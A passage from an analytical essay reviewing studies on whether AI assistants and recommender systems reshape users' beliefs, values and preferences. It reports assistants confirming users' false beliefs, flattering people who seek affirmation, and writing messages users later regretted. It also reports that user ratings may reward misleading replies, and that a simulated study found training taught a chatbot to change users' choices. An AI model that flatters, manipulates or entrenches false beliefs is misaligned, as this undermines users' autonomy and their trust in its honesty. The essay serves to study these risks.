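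Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, risk to people's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

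A conversation can put a person at risk without changing them. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who could easily mislead a patient because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but who may not do so. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually could not tell what a user had valued before or did afterward. In the conversations that put beliefs at risk, the assistant mostly agreed with something the user already believed, and most users were looking for confirmation. The assistant may have entrenched those beliefs, but it did not necessarily create them.

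The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018 percent, a user had acted against her values, for instance by sending a message that the assistant had written and that she later regretted. Some of these users said "It wasn't me." I think this regret is evidence that their wants hadn't changed, because a person has to keep her old standards to feel that she has broken them. The researchers found no case of a user adopting values that weren't hers, but people rarely notice such a change, let alone report it to the assistant in the same conversation.

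### What users reward

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones. A company that trained an assistant directly on such ratings might therefore reward it for misleading people who don't notice. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

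Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Possible causes include changes in the assistant, in who gave ratings, and in how willing those people were to discuss personal problems, but Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

The researchers also tested the effect of training more directly. Developers train assistants using scores from a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that a standard preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies did not change much. Training with such a model would therefore do little either to push an assistant toward taking over people's decisions or to prevent it.

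### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Randomized trials can show changes in people that transcripts cannot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. Each person was then randomly assigned a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

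The gap looks different beside people's first choices, which one can work out from the group sizes in the paper's statistical tests.

| Partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The estimated effect of the partner is

$$(70.1-67.7)-(45.5-62.2)=19.1$$

percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the people who talked to a person. They became more willing to talk to a person again, while those who talked to an AI stayed about where they were. The trial had no group that chatted with nobody, so we don't know how the answers would have drifted without a chat. Still, the figures give little reason to think that five minutes with an AI turned many people away from human company.

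What people learned about their partners could explain much of the effect. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgmental. The trial shows a change in which partner people said they would choose, but it can't show whether what they wanted from a conversation changed.

Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People's preferences for discussing personal matters moved toward AI and away from humans when the conversations turned personal, but not when they talked about other things. The trial is better evidence of a lasting change than a question asked right after a chat. But everyone in it used ChatGPT, so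 it can't show how their preferences would have changed without it.

A chatbot can change people's moral judgments for weeks if someone designs it to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports on randomized conversations with a chatbot that argued for a particular moral view. People judged violations of norms more leniently or more strictly, depending on which way the chatbot argued. The shifts lasted at least two weeks and grew, so retention would be above 1 by the formula used for the delivery driver. These were changes in the judgments people reported, which they might not act on. The researchers also chose which way the chatbot argued, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant has this effect.

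### Small effects in recommender experiments

Experiments on recommender systems have run for longer and on more people, and several have found little change in opinions. For "How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?" (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. Over three months around the 2020 US election, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Turning off an algorithm may not undo years of its influence, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when people first start using one.

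In "Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects", Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people politically slanted recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions about policy. The exposure was short, so small effects could still build up over years.

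What people consume seems easier to change than what they think. In a field experiment at Spotify (Holtz et al., 2020), personalized recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29 percent compared with a list of popular podcasts, but reduced the variety in what each person listened to by about 11.5 percent. People who listen to a narrower range of podcasts may be easier to serve, but the experiment doesn't show that their tastes narrowed, since they may have just found what they liked sooner.

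These studies measured attitudes, listening and stated choices. None tested whether people had become easier to predict, the change that would benefit the commuter's assistant.

### Who chose the direction?

Some users notice that an assistant is adapting to them too much and try to correct it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas to see if it would object, or by pretending to be someone else. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or told it to play a critic. But some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted constant affirmation and asked for it. The posts can't show how common either group is, because people who never notice flattery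 don't write about it.

A person can change after using an assistant without the assistant having reshaped her in any strong sense. In the preference experiments and the moral conversations, researchers chose the direction in which people should move. Many of the Claude users whose beliefs were at risk already held those beliefs and asked for support. The trials by Shi and colleagues come closer to reshaping by an assistant, because the AI in the short chats had instructions to be supportive and empathetic, not to win people over to AI. Any change in participants' preferences was a side effect that no training had rewarded.

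Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot learned to change users' choices when training rewarded it for doing so, but the users were simulated. None of these studies shows that real people changed because training had rewarded an assistant for changing them.
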